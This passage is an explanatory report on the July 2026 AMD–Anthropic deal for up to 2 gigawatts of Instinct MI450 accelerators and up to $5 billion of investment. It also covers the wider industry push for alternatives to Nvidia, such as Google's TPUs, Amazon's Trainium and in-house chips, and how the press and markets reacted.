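# The July 2026 AMD–Anthropic deal and the industry push to reduce dependence on Nvidia

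## What did AMD and Anthropic agree to?

On 22 July 2026, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newest AI chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD is an American semiconductor company that sells processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models. Much of the interest in the deal concerned Nvidia, which is by far the largest seller of AI chips and already supplies Anthropic.

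AMD's sales were rising quickly when it made the deal. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows revenue of $11.5 billion in the three months to 27 June 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Data center products brought in $6.7 billion of that, about double the amount a year earlier. Anthropic was still a private company in July. It went public in November, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest offering on record.

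The chips in the deal are AI accelerators, which do the calculations needed to train AI models and to run them for users (engineers call the running "inference"). Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first built to draw video game images but also suit the calculations inside a neural network. A large model needs thousands of accelerators working together, so manufacturers now sell them in cabinets called racks, which also hold ordinary processors, memory and the networking that connects everything. AMD's rack is called Helios, and Nvidia's competing generation of chips and racks is called Vera Rubin.

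Buyers on this scale measure their chip orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes by the comparison Reuters used. A gigawatt of chips is the number of chips that, together with their supporting equipment, draw that much electricity. The unit is convenient because electricity supply is often what limits a data center, but it can mislead because it doesn't measure how much computing the chips can do.

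A second source is another supplier whose product can do the same job, so a buyer doesn't have to depend on one seller. Whether AMD is a real second source to Nvidia depends on its products and sales.

### The announcement, clause by clause

The two companies described the deal in a joint press release on AMD's website. The release is a few hundred words long, not counting the legal cautions, and most of its wording gives the companies flexibility.

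The hardware clause covers up to 2 gigawatts of the Instinct MI450 series, AMD's 2026 generation of accelerators. Anthropic is to receive the MI455X model in complete Helios racks, with AMD's EPYC "Venice" processors, Pensando networking and ROCm software. Each rack holds 72 accelerators and 31 terabytes of fast memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. The Pensando chips monitor the hardware, spread network traffic evenly and encrypt it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Because Anthropic is taking AMD's whole system, AMD gets more revenue per accelerator, and Anthropic's engineers have to get used to AMD's networking and software as well as its GPUs.

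The companies announced a maximum ("up to") but no minimum, so a deployment of 1 gigawatt, or much less, would be consistent with the announcement. The contract may set a minimum, but neither company has published one.

AMD and Anthropic wrote in their announcement that Anthropic would "deploy" the chips, which could mean either owning them or renting them from a cloud company. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, spoke in the same announcement of "securing the capacity we need", which also leaves open who would own the hardware. Most of the coverage reported that Anthropic was buying the chips. The owner would place the orders with AMD and be left with the equipment if Anthropic's needs changed.

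The companies said that deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027, and gave no date for the second. Tom's Hardware reported that the first gigawatt was scheduled to "come online" in that half-year, and The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* reported that it would ship then. Either would be a much stronger promise than the companies made. They would meet their stated date if a first batch of racks went live on 30 June 2027, and the rest of the gigawatt could follow over months or years.

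Anthropic also has to share AMD's early output with other customers. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI was due to receive its first gigawatt of AMD capacity in the second half of 2026 and that Oracle was about to start deploying 50,000 MI450 chips. If AMD fell behind on those orders, Anthropic's racks could presumably be delayed too.

Anthropic was already using AMD hardware before the deal. The companies said the new deployment builds on its "existing use" of the MI355X, AMD's previous accelerator. Days before the announcement, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported finding Anthropic's name in a configuration file that an AMD senior director had left in a public code repository. The file listed Anthropic as a customer with the maximum 30 priority points, the same tier as Meta. Tom's Hardware called the July announcement the first official confirmation that Claude already ran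 on AMD chips. Neither company disclosed how many MI355X chips Anthropic had or what it used them for, but having some experience with AMD's hardware makes Anthropic's much larger commitment look less risky.

AMD and Anthropic also agreed to a "multiyear engineering collaboration" on software, which may eventually matter as much as the hardware. Staff at both companies will use Claude to tune workloads for AMD's Instinct GPUs and to speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's software for programming them. ROCm includes a compiler, which translates a customer's model into a form that AMD chips can run, and tools that make training and inference faster. It has to catch up with CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent, for which programmers have written much of the world's AI code. The collaboration gives Anthropic a platform that fits its models better and gives AMD improvements that it could, in principle,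 pass on to every other Instinct customer, although the companies did not explain who would own the resulting code.

AMD will also "broadly adopt" Claude across its engineering and product development teams, making it a customer of Anthropic as well as a supplier. The companies gave no number of users and no spending commitment, so it is hard to tell whether this is a significant contract or a courtesy between business partners.

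AMD "has committed" to buying a stake in Anthropic for up to $5 billion "in the future", but the commitment as worded has no minimum, date or price per share. The full amount would be a large outlay for AMD, which held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it was small relative to Anthropic's value. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* put it at less than one percent of the $965 billion at which investors then valued the company, and it works out to about half of one percent.

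Under the announced terms, AMD invests cash in Anthropic in exchange for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic receives no AMD shares. In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, by contrast, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares (around a tenth of the company) once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Some investors worry that both kinds of deal inflate the demand for chips.

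### What the press added

*AMD Enters Major Deal with Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News, puts the value of the servers at tens of billions of dollars, a figure AMD and Anthropic left out of their release. This fits with earlier statements by AMD executives that a gigawatt of computing can cost "double-digit billions". At the bottom of that range, two gigawatts would cost $20 billion. The Reuters figure is an estimate for the full deployment, however, and the deal is for "up to" two gigawatts, so the actual value could be lower.

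Reuters reported in the same story that AMD's investment depended on Anthropic reaching certain deployment milestones, but did not list them. Such a condition would protect AMD, which would pay for its Anthropic shares only as its chips went into service, and would give Anthropic a reason to keep to the schedule.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the deal. According to Reuters' summary of its report, Anthropic would run some of the chips in its own data centers and lease further capacity from cloud providers and neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. The choice of "deploy" over "buy" therefore seems deliberate, because if a neocloud orders the racks and Anthropic rents them, AMD's direct customer is the neocloud.

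The Journal also reported that AMD was discussing a financial backstop for the data center leases that Anthropic would sign in the coming years. Under this kind of guarantee, AMD would have to cover some or all of the rent if Anthropic failed to pay. Landlords and their lenders like such guarantees because a data center lease can run for many years, and a guarantor with a strong balance sheet makes the building cheaper to finance. AMD would pay nothing for the guarantee at signing, but it might owe a lot later if AI demand slumped, when its own sales would also be suffering.

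These were talks, and neither company mentioned them in the announcement. The release does not confirm that AMD has guaranteed anything for Anthropic. Its legal cautions mention AMD's ability to meet its obligations "under guarantees, leases and other commercial commitments", but this is part of a long list of risks to AMD's whole business, including gray-market sales and climate change.

| Term | What AMD and Anthropic announced | What the press reported |
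|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 2 gigawatts, no minimum | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Timing | First gigawatt begins in the first half of 2027 | Nothing on the second gigawatt |
| Ownership of the chips | Anthropic will "deploy" them | Some in Anthropic's own data centers, some leased |
| AMD's investment | Up to $5 billion, "in the future" | Depends on deployment milestones |
| Lease guarantee | No mention | AMD in talks to provide one |

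### How many chips are in a gigawatt?

Neither company said how many chips the deal covers. BTW Media noted that converting the gigawatts into a number of accelerators requires assumptions about rack design, utilization and power, because the companies have not published those details. A rough estimate still gives a sense of scale and shows how imprecise the headline figure is.

The number of racks is one gigawatt, or 1,000,000 kilowatts, divided by the power each rack needs, including its share of the cooling. Multiplying the number of racks by 72 gives the number of accelerators.

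Rack power is the weak point of this estimate because AMD's announcement contains no figure for Helios. The estimate assumes that a full rack draws 200 kilowatts, or about 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator including its share of the processors and networking, and that cooling and electrical losses add 20%. Each rack would then need 240 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would power about 4,170 racks holding 300,000 accelerators. The full 2 gigawatts would power 600,000 accelerators.

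Both assumptions could easily be wrong. It is also unclear whether the companies' "gigawatt" covers the whole site or only the computing equipment. If it covers only the computing equipment, the power for cooling is additional, and each gigawatt can run more chips.

| Assumed power per rack | Accelerators per gigawatt, racks only | Accelerators per gigawatt, with 20% for cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|
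| 150 kW | 480,000 | 400,000 |
| 200 kW | 360,000 | 300,000 |
| 250 kW | 288,000 | 240,000 |

The highest estimate is twice the lowest under the same contract terms, but the deal is very large by any of these measures. For comparison, Oracle's 50,000 chips would fill about 700 Helios racks and, on the middle assumptions, use roughly 170 megawatts, or a sixth of Anthropic's first gigawatt.

The table's figures can be roughly checked against Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent in full. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and, according to Reuters, 300 megawatts of capacity, or about 1.4 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, a gigawatt would support about 730,000 accelerators, far more than any figure in the table, and a 72-chip rack would need just under 100 kilowatts with everything included.

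The gap most likely exists because accelerators now draw much more power. Colossus 1 uses earlier chips, and each new generation has tended to draw more power and do considerably more computing with it. The assumed 200 kilowatts may also be too high. In either case, 1 gigawatt of MI455X accelerators and 1 gigawatt of an older Nvidia model would cost a similar amount to power but differ widely in the number of chips and the computing they deliver.

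### What the companies have disclosed since July

AMD restated the deal at its Advancing AI event the day after the announcement, describing it as up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) named Anthropic among the AI labs and cloud providers by which Helios "is being deployed". That phrasing is probably loose, since the list groups customers at quite different stages. Taken literally, it would mean Anthropic was ahead of schedule.

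The schedule has not publicly changed. As of 11 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) still gave the first half of 2027 as AMD's expected start for the first gigawatt.

Companies must disclose the revenue they still expect to earn under signed contracts. In its quarterly report, AMD put this at $222 million as of 27 June 2026 for contracts with an original term of more than a year. By then it had already announced a multi-year arrangement with OpenAI, which Reuters had described as worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and one with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts. This suggests that AMD does not count these headline gigawatts as firm long-term contracts for accounting purposes, and that customers make binding commitments later, when they place shorter-term orders. The figure excludes the Anthropic deal, which came after the quarter closed.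 If AMD structured that deal the same way, most of the "up to" 2 gigawatts was planned but not yet ordered in July.

In October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to the regulator before selling shares to the public, with 33 exhibits attached. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, as well as a chip lease, but no agreement with AMD. Anthropic blacked out many of the prices in these contracts, but the exhibits show that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips, at 9% interest in normal conditions. The equivalent terms with AMD, including any minimum purchase or lease guarantee, remain private.

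The November amendments included a new plan for Anthropic to sell $26 billion of shares privately alongside its public offering, with about $2.5 billion going to AMD. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists the other buyers as Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. If the offering went ahead, each would pay the public offering price. AMD's purchase counts toward the $5 billion maximum it pledged in July.

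The shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), they carry the same rights as the ordinary Class A shares, except that holders can vote only when the law requires it and the shares generally convert to Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The shares therefore give AMD a financial stake but no say in how Anthropic chooses its chips.

On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering, at $83 a share, and the private placement had closed. The placement sold 313,253,007 shares for about $26.0 billion (overfeed.news, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*, 2026). Since that is the full amount planned, AMD presumably bought its part, which would be around 30 million shares at $83 each.

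This is hard to reconcile with the July report about milestones. AMD has apparently spent half of its pledge months before the first Helios racks are due at Anthropic, on terms that depended on a stock market listing. The milestones may apply only to the second half of the money, or the first milestone may have been something easier than a working gigawatt, such as a signed order. AMD has up to $2.5 billion of its commitment left, and the companies have not disclosed what Anthropic must do to receive it.

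## Why do large buyers of AI chips want alternatives to Nvidia?

Anthropic was already using Nvidia's chips when it agreed to take AMD's, and most of the companies now looking for other suppliers are Nvidia customers too. They have four main reasons, though not all are reasons to buy less from Nvidia. Nvidia's prices are high, computing of every kind is scarce, a buyer with alternatives can bargain, and some chips suit a particular job better than a general-purpose GPU does.

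### Nvidia's prices

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the three months to 25 October 2026. This means that for every $100 customers paid, Nvidia had about $75 left after the direct costs of its products, which are mostly manufacturing, memory and assembly. Operating expenses, which include research and sales staff, were $9.2 billion, only 8% of the $115.8 billion in revenue.

The margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells, but data center products made up 93% of revenue that quarter, so the margin on AI hardware is probably close to that average. A rival that spent the same $25 on its product and accepted a 50% margin could charge $50. But a smaller rival probably pays more for its parts, and its product may do less work.

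Amazon has the clearest view of what Nvidia's profit margin costs a large buyer, because its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), both buys Nvidia's chips and designs its own accelerator, Trainium. In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium would, at scale, save Amazon "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" (capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers). He also expected an operating margin several percentage points higher than if Amazon relied on other companies' chips for inference. AWS had revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*), so three percentage points across all of AWS would be worth about $1.4 billion a quarter.

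Amazon makes money from Trainium, so its forecasts may be generous. But when Jassy wrote the letter, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, and saving even $10 billion a year would justify a large team of chip designers.

### Scarce computing

The big cloud companies can't install chips fast enough to meet demand. Converge Digest reported that AWS didn't have enough capacity to serve all its demand in April. By late October, it was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as quickly, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

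Google also has a major shortage of AI computing, which has fueled tensions inside the company and forced its cloud division to turn down deals with outside customers, according to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $920 million a month to rent a data center, and has limited how much Meta can use Google's models, 정 (2026) reported in *구글, 제미나이 전용 AI칩 개발⋯기존 TPU와 병행 생산* for the South Korean outlet iNews24.

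Limited supply from Nvidia can't fully explain Google's shortage, because Google has designed its own accelerators for over a decade. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips and compete for its production lines. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If those commitments tie up factory time or memory, less is left for everyone else, including companies that want to replace Nvidia.

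Electricity is another limit. A buyer with plenty of power and too few chips gains from any second supplier, but a buyer that has run out of power gains only if the second supplier's chips do more work per watt.

### Chips that fit the job

A GPU can run almost any AI model, and buyers value that flexibility because model designs keep changing. But the flexibility takes extra energy and circuitry, and a company that runs the same few models all day may not need it.

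Training and inference also place different demands on a chip. In training, thousands of accelerators adjust one model together and constantly exchange results, so the connections between them matter a great deal. In inference, the chip has to fetch the finished model's stored numbers from memory each time it produces a token (a small piece of an answer), so fast memory and short delays matter more.

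In April 2026, Google unveiled separate chips for building models (the TPU 8t) and running them (the TPU 8i), according to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026). Earlier generations had not included a purpose-built pair. The case for specializing gets stronger as inference grows, because a large enough market can cover the cost of a single-purpose chip. At AWS, inference already brings in "well over" half of AI revenue, according to Jassy.

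### What it costs to switch

Code written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on other chips, so high prices alone don't make a buyer switch.

Suppose an Nvidia rack costs 100 and a rival's rack does 90% of its work. The rival's rack is then worth 90 to the buyer, minus the cost of adapting the software. That adaptation might cost, say, 500 in engineers' time, which the buyer pays once, however many racks it buys.

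| Rival racks bought | Adaptation cost per rack | What each rival rack is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 89.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 89.95 |

If the rival charges 87 per rack, a buyer saves 3 per rack before paying the fixed switching cost of 500. After that cost, a buyer of 1,000 racks comes out ahead by 2.5 per rack, while a buyer of 100 racks loses 2 per rack and should stay with Nvidia. The break-even order is 500 divided by 3, or about 167 racks. The largest buyers therefore switch first, even if the rival offers everyone the same price and product.

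Part of the cost of switching recurs, because engineers have to retune their code for each new generation of chips. The cost also depends on how many different programs the buyer runs. An AI company such as Anthropic is close to the ideal case for switching because it runs a small number of models on an enormous number of chips. A cloud company rents chips to thousands of customers who write their own code, and it can't adapt that code for them. It can switch more freely when it controls the software. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets customers use AI models without handling the chips, and Amazon runs most of Bedrock's inference on its own Trainium chips.

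In his April letter, quoted by The Daily Upside, Jassy said customers want better value for money, but that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA".

### Bargaining without leaving

A rival to Nvidia can save a buyer money even if the buyer never uses the rival's chips. Suppose the rival in the example cuts its price to 80 per rack, and the buyer needs as much computing as 1,000 of the rival's racks or 900 of Nvidia's can provide. The rival's racks would cost 80,000, plus 500 for the software, while Nvidia's would cost 90,000. To keep the order, Nvidia would have to cut its price from 100 to about 89 per rack. The buyer would then save 9,500, and its engineers wouldn't have to change any code.

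A buyer a tenth of the size gains less from making the same threat. It would pay the rival 8,500 in total, so Nvidia needs to lower its price only to about 94.

A customer's threat to switch suppliers works only if Nvidia believes the customer could do it. The threat is more convincing from a company that has already run serious work on AMD's or Google's chips, and this may be reason enough to buy some of a rival's chips. The threat is weaker during a shortage, however, because Nvidia can sell the racks to another waiting customer.

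There is little public evidence on whether the tactic works, because Nvidia and its customers keep their prices private. Nvidia's gross margin was 1.4 percentage points higher in the October quarter than a year earlier, which doesn't suggest widespread discounts. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, which would be a noticeable drop, but either more expensive parts or price cuts could cause it.

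### Leaving Nvidia or adding to it

In the example so far, the buyer can have as many Nvidia racks as it wants. A shortage changes how much it would pay for a rival's rack. Suppose an Nvidia rack would earn the buyer 150 after running costs, and a rival's rack, doing 90% as much work, would earn 135. If Nvidia has sold out, the buyer's alternative is to leave its building empty, so it would rationally pay up to 135, less the adaptation cost, for the rival's rack, even though that is more than Nvidia charges for a better one.

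A buyer that turns to AMD because it can't get enough Nvidia racks would still buy more of them if it could, while a company that objects to Nvidia's prices would not. The announcement of an AMD deal looks the same in both cases, but the companies' later purchases should differ.

| What the buyer mainly wants | What it would do if Nvidia had more to deliver | What its purchases should look like |
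|---|---|---|
| To leave Nvidia | Turn much of it down | Rivals' chips replace Nvidia's |
| More computing | Take it | Orders rise with every supplier, Nvidia included |
| A better price | Take it at a discount | Enough from a rival to make the threat real |

Most large buyers probably want some mixture of these, and adding a supplier is easier than dropping one. Google has the most established alternative to Nvidia of any buyer, but it is still buying Nvidia's newest product, Vera Rubin, presumably because some of its cloud customers ask for it. secwatch.observer lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the companies already receiving Vera Rubin racks.

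### Two ways to get other chips

A company that wants an alternative to Nvidia's accelerators can buy another vendor's GPUs or design its own chip. For now, the other vendor is mostly AMD, which pays for the design and sells a finished rack that any customer can install in its own data center. The customer still pays AMD a profit margin and has to move its code off Nvidia's CUDA.

A company that designs its own chip avoids paying a chip vendor's margin on every unit, but it has to pay for the design up front. The company decides what the chip should do, a partner such as Broadcom usually helps turn that plan into a physical layout, and TSMC makes the chip. The first working version can take years, and AI models may have changed by then.

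Scale matters even more here than in switching. Suppose, in the units of the earlier example, that a company spends 50,000 on a design and can then build racks for 40 each, with each rack replacing Nvidia hardware that costs 90. It saves 50 per rack, so it needs 1,000 racks to recover the money. The largest cloud operators, often called hyperscalers, can easily reach that number, but a bank or a university never would.

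### Google's TPU

Google began using its first tensor processing unit, or TPU, in its own data centers in 2015. It designed the chip to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of a neural network's computation. According to Asianet Newsable, Google developed the TPU with its TensorFlow software, and Broadcom helps with the design.

By 2026 Google was running most of its cloud AI infrastructure on TPUs, as Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026) noted. No other company has moved as much of its AI work onto its own chip. Google links its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in "superpods" of 9,216 chips, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*.

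For years, outsiders could only rent TPUs inside Google's cloud. Google now also sells complete TPU systems for customers' own data centers, and has agreed to offer them through Oracle and Crux AI. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that the division had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. Kurian called TPU system sales a meaningful contributor to growth, but most of the division's revenue still came from its ordinary cloud platform. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would ship 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL Stock Leans On TPU Strength Amid Shaky 2026*.

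Software has slowed the adoption of TPUs by outside customers. Google built the chip around TensorFlow, but most AI developers came to prefer PyTorch, a competing set of programming tools that began at Meta. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to let developers run PyTorch code on TPUs with little rewriting. In the switching example, this would lower the fixed cost of switching, which was 500. If that cost fell to 50, the break-even order at a price of 87 would drop from 167 racks to 17, and many more companies could afford to switch. Meta could benefit too, since it has reportedly considered renting and buying TPUs.

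### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon got into chips by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design company, in 2015. Annapurna's engineers designed Graviton, an ordinary server processor, and then Trainium, which Amazon announced in 2020.

Demand for Trainium looks strong, though the evidence comes mainly from Amazon. The second generation had largely sold out by April 2026. The third, which began shipping early in the year and offers 30% to 40% more performance for the money, was nearly fully booked. Customers had also reserved a good part of the fourth, which was about 18 months from general release.

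Amazon's chip business brings in more than $20 billion a year at its current rate, and Jassy estimated it would bring in about $50 billion if Amazon sold the chips on the open market as Nvidia does, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s chip business could be worth $50 billion, Jassy says* (2026). Both numbers include Graviton and the networking chip Nitro, so they overstate the challenge to Nvidia. Amazon doesn't yet sell Trainium outside its own cloud but intends to by the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

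Microsoft and Meta followed with their own chips in 2023. Meta presented MTIA in May. It first designed the chip to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, a narrower job than running a large language model. Microsoft announced its Maia accelerator in November. Stocktwits reported that both companies were expanding their chip programs in 2026 and that Meta had rolled out a new generation of MTIA.

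Meta's and Microsoft's chip programs have no public usage figures comparable to Google's or Amazon's. Meta has also turned to AMD, and Microsoft is receiving Nvidia's latest racks, which suggests that their own chips meet only part of their needs.

AI companies are now starting to develop their own chips too. OpenAI unveiled its first chip, made with Broadcom, in June 2026, according to Tech Brew. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has held preliminary talks with Samsung about a chip of its own.

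### Google's "Frozen" chip

On 20 July 2026, two days before the AMD deal, The Information reported that Google was working on a new kind of chip for its Gemini models, citing two people with direct knowledge of the project. Staff call it "Frozen v2", and Google had not announced it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told CNBC that such research was central to its approach and that "not every project moves into production", according to OODA Loop.

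An ordinary accelerator loads a model as software. Frozen v2 would have part of Gemini's architecture, the fixed arrangement of steps through which the model processes text, built into the silicon. This would let the chip do fewer calculations and move data over shorter distances. Google's engineers project that it could produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the latest TPUs.

James (2026) reported in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* that an earlier version of the project would also have fixed the model's weights in the chip. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Google changes them with every new model, so a chip with fixed weights could go out of date within months. With only the architecture fixed, the same chip could run later versions of Gemini, as long as Google kept the underlying design.

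Google hopes to deploy the chip in 2028, but its engineers are still deciding how much of the model to build into it. Quartz described the work as exploratory, with planned production far below that of TPUs. Even so, if Google used a tenth of Gemini's electricity for Frozen chips, and they achieved the low end of the projection, Gemini's total output would rise by half.

News of Google's Frozen project came out in the same week as the AMD deal. Google runs Gemini mainly on its own TPUs, so Frozen would mostly take over work from those chips rather than from Nvidia's. The project is therefore less a sign of trouble for Nvidia than evidence that Google is short of computing power, and of how much efficiency it can gain from a single-purpose chip.

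### Trading one dependence for another

A drawback of in-house chips is that most of their users depend on another company for them. A customer that moves its code from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs now depends on Google, which competes with many of its TPU customers in AI models. Oracle may host the machines, but Google still controls the design and supply. When chips are scarce, Google has to choose between its own models and its customers, and it has already turned customers away. Amazon's chip customers are even more dependent on Amazon until Trainium becomes available outside AWS.

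Companies with their own AI chips also depend on suppliers. Broadcom helps design Google's training chip, worked on OpenAI's first chip and has agreed to give Anthropic credit on its chip rent. Google seems aware of this dependence, since it gave the job of designing the TPU 8i to the Taiwanese company MediaTek.

Relying on several suppliers is safer than relying on one if the buyer can move its work between them. But only the biggest buyers can afford this, because they have to adapt their software to each new type of chip. If a company splits 1,000 racks evenly between Nvidia and three rivals, and spends 500 units of money adapting its software to each rival's chips, the cost is 2 units for each of the 750 non-Nvidia racks, which is easily affordable. For a company with 100 racks, the same work would cost 20 units per non-Nvidia rack, more than the rivals' chips are likely to save it.

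TSMC also makes most of the alternatives to Nvidia's chips. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would interrupt supplies of Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs, TPUs and Trainium at the same time, even for a customer that had divided its orders among them. Anthropic's talks with Samsung could lead to a chip made in Samsung's own factories, and Tesla plans to use Intel's factories for its future data center chips.

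## How did the press and analysts read the deal in July 2026?

In July 2026, some journalists described the search for other suppliers as a rebellion against Nvidia. On 22 July, around when news of the Anthropic deal broke, the Israeli business newspaper Globes published an analysis by Nevo Trabelsi (2026) titled *ענקיות הטכנולוגיה לוקחות את המרד באנבידיה לשלב הבא* ("The tech giants are taking the rebellion against Nvidia to the next stage").

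Trabelsi's headline and summary are about two other events of that week, Google's new chip for Gemini and AMD's expanded work with Microsoft, and don't mention Anthropic. The headline is therefore not Globes's verdict on the Anthropic deal, although the timing makes it easy to read it as one.

"Rebellion" is a strong word even for those two events. Trabelsi wrote that Google had unveiled its chip, Frozen v2, but the public knew of it only from a leak, and it would mostly handle work that would otherwise run on Google's own TPUs. The Microsoft news was firmer. AMD (2026) announced on 20 July that Microsoft would install Helios racks at scale in Azure, its cloud service, to run advanced AI models for itself and its customers. Microsoft went on to take Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks as well.

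The Microsoft and Anthropic deals may also overlap. Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar suspected in *AMD* (2026) that Microsoft's order covered some of the same hardware as AMD's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies run models on Azure. If Anthropic rented half a gigawatt of its AMD chips from Azure, for example, those chips would count toward both announcements, but AMD would sell them only once. Adding up that week's headlines could therefore overstate how much business was moving to AMD.

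### Early signs of the deal

Rumors of a large new customer for the MI450 had circulated since April. In *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*, Mujtaba of the hardware site Wccftech reported "recent chatter" that Anthropic would use the chips, and attributed the move to supply shortages. He named no source but turned out to be right about both the customer and the chip. Anthropic had just signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, so AMD was joining a growing list of suppliers.

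Better evidence came on Monday 20 July, when SemiAnalysis posted on X what it had found in the AMD director's public code. In the Wallstreetcn article *Anthropic被曝测试AMD GPU，AI巨头正在系统性降低单一算力依赖*, 赵 considered the code fairly credible because a senior AMD employee had published it, but still allowed that the deal might not be real. 赵 expected Anthropic to become a new AMD customer. Two days later, the companies revealed that Anthropic was already using AMD's previous accelerator, so the news was the size of the next order and AMD's investment.

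### How AMD's shares moved

AMD's share price on 22 July is an imperfect measure of what investors thought of the deal, because the rumor was already public. The shares opened lower, as did those of several other large chipmakers, and then recovered. By 12:35 p.m. in New York they were up 2.5% at $558.06, according to Briefing.com's *AMD moves higher following Anthropic partnership* (2026). Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) put the rise at 2.4%, and Morningstar at about 2%. Barchart's *What a Major Anthropic Chip Deal Really Means for AMD Stock*, published a few days later, gives 1.45%, which is probably the gain at the close.

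Tolomia (2026), in Quartz's *AMD signed Anthropic as its next major AI chip customer*, gave a much larger figure, reporting that AMD's shares had risen 8.11% on Wednesday. That gain came on Tuesday, 21 July, the day before the announcement, when AMD closed at $544.43 (Dow Jones Newswires, *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Stock Rises 8.1%, Outperforms Market*, 2026). The Next Web dated the announcement to Tuesday, which would also make the gain look like a reaction to the deal.

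Some of Tuesday's buyers may have acted on the SemiAnalysis post, but there were other reasons to buy. Webull's *Why Is AMD Stock Soaring Tuesday?* (2026) attributes AMD's early gains to the launch of Helios, the company's upcoming Advancing AI event and a generally optimistic market. Intel and Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, had nothing to do with Anthropic's order, yet they rose 8.6% and 7.4% that day.

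AMD's 1.45% gain that day was worth about $13 billion, based on Barchart's valuation of the company at about $880 billion. John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, estimated that the full 2 gigawatts would bring AMD about $27.2 billion in revenue. At AMD's usual gross margin of about 55%, that would produce $15 billion in gross profit, spread over several years and before paying for research and sales staff. If the deal caused the $13 billion gain, that would be a generous valuation of the deal.

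The gain didn't last. Barchart's figures imply the shares were at roughly $521 by 26 July, about 4% below their close before the announcement.

### Did the deal hurt Nvidia?

The harshest description came from the Hungarian business site Economx, where Zádori (2026) called the deal a "brutal blow to Nvidia" in the headline of *Brutális csapás az Nvidiára*. Zádori briefly described the terms and AMD's prospects, and cited analysts who thought AMD's competitive position had improved, but identified no order Nvidia had lost and no analyst who had lowered a forecast for Nvidia. *AMD rückt Nvidia auf die Pelle* (2026), a German article on FinanzNachrichten.de, has a more cautious headline, a question about whether Helios will become the "Nvidia destroyer".

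The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost made a fuller argument on 28 July. In TMTPost's *AMD，撬动AI芯片的旧格局？*, the writer claimed that Nvidia's largest customers were "fleeing" and called the AMD contract Anthropic's plan for replacing Nvidia. AMD now had 14 gigawatts of announced deployments from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together, and AI coding tools were making it easier to move software off CUDA. TMTPost also added up the computing that Anthropic had arranged:

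| Supplier | Chips | Capacity in TMTPost's count |
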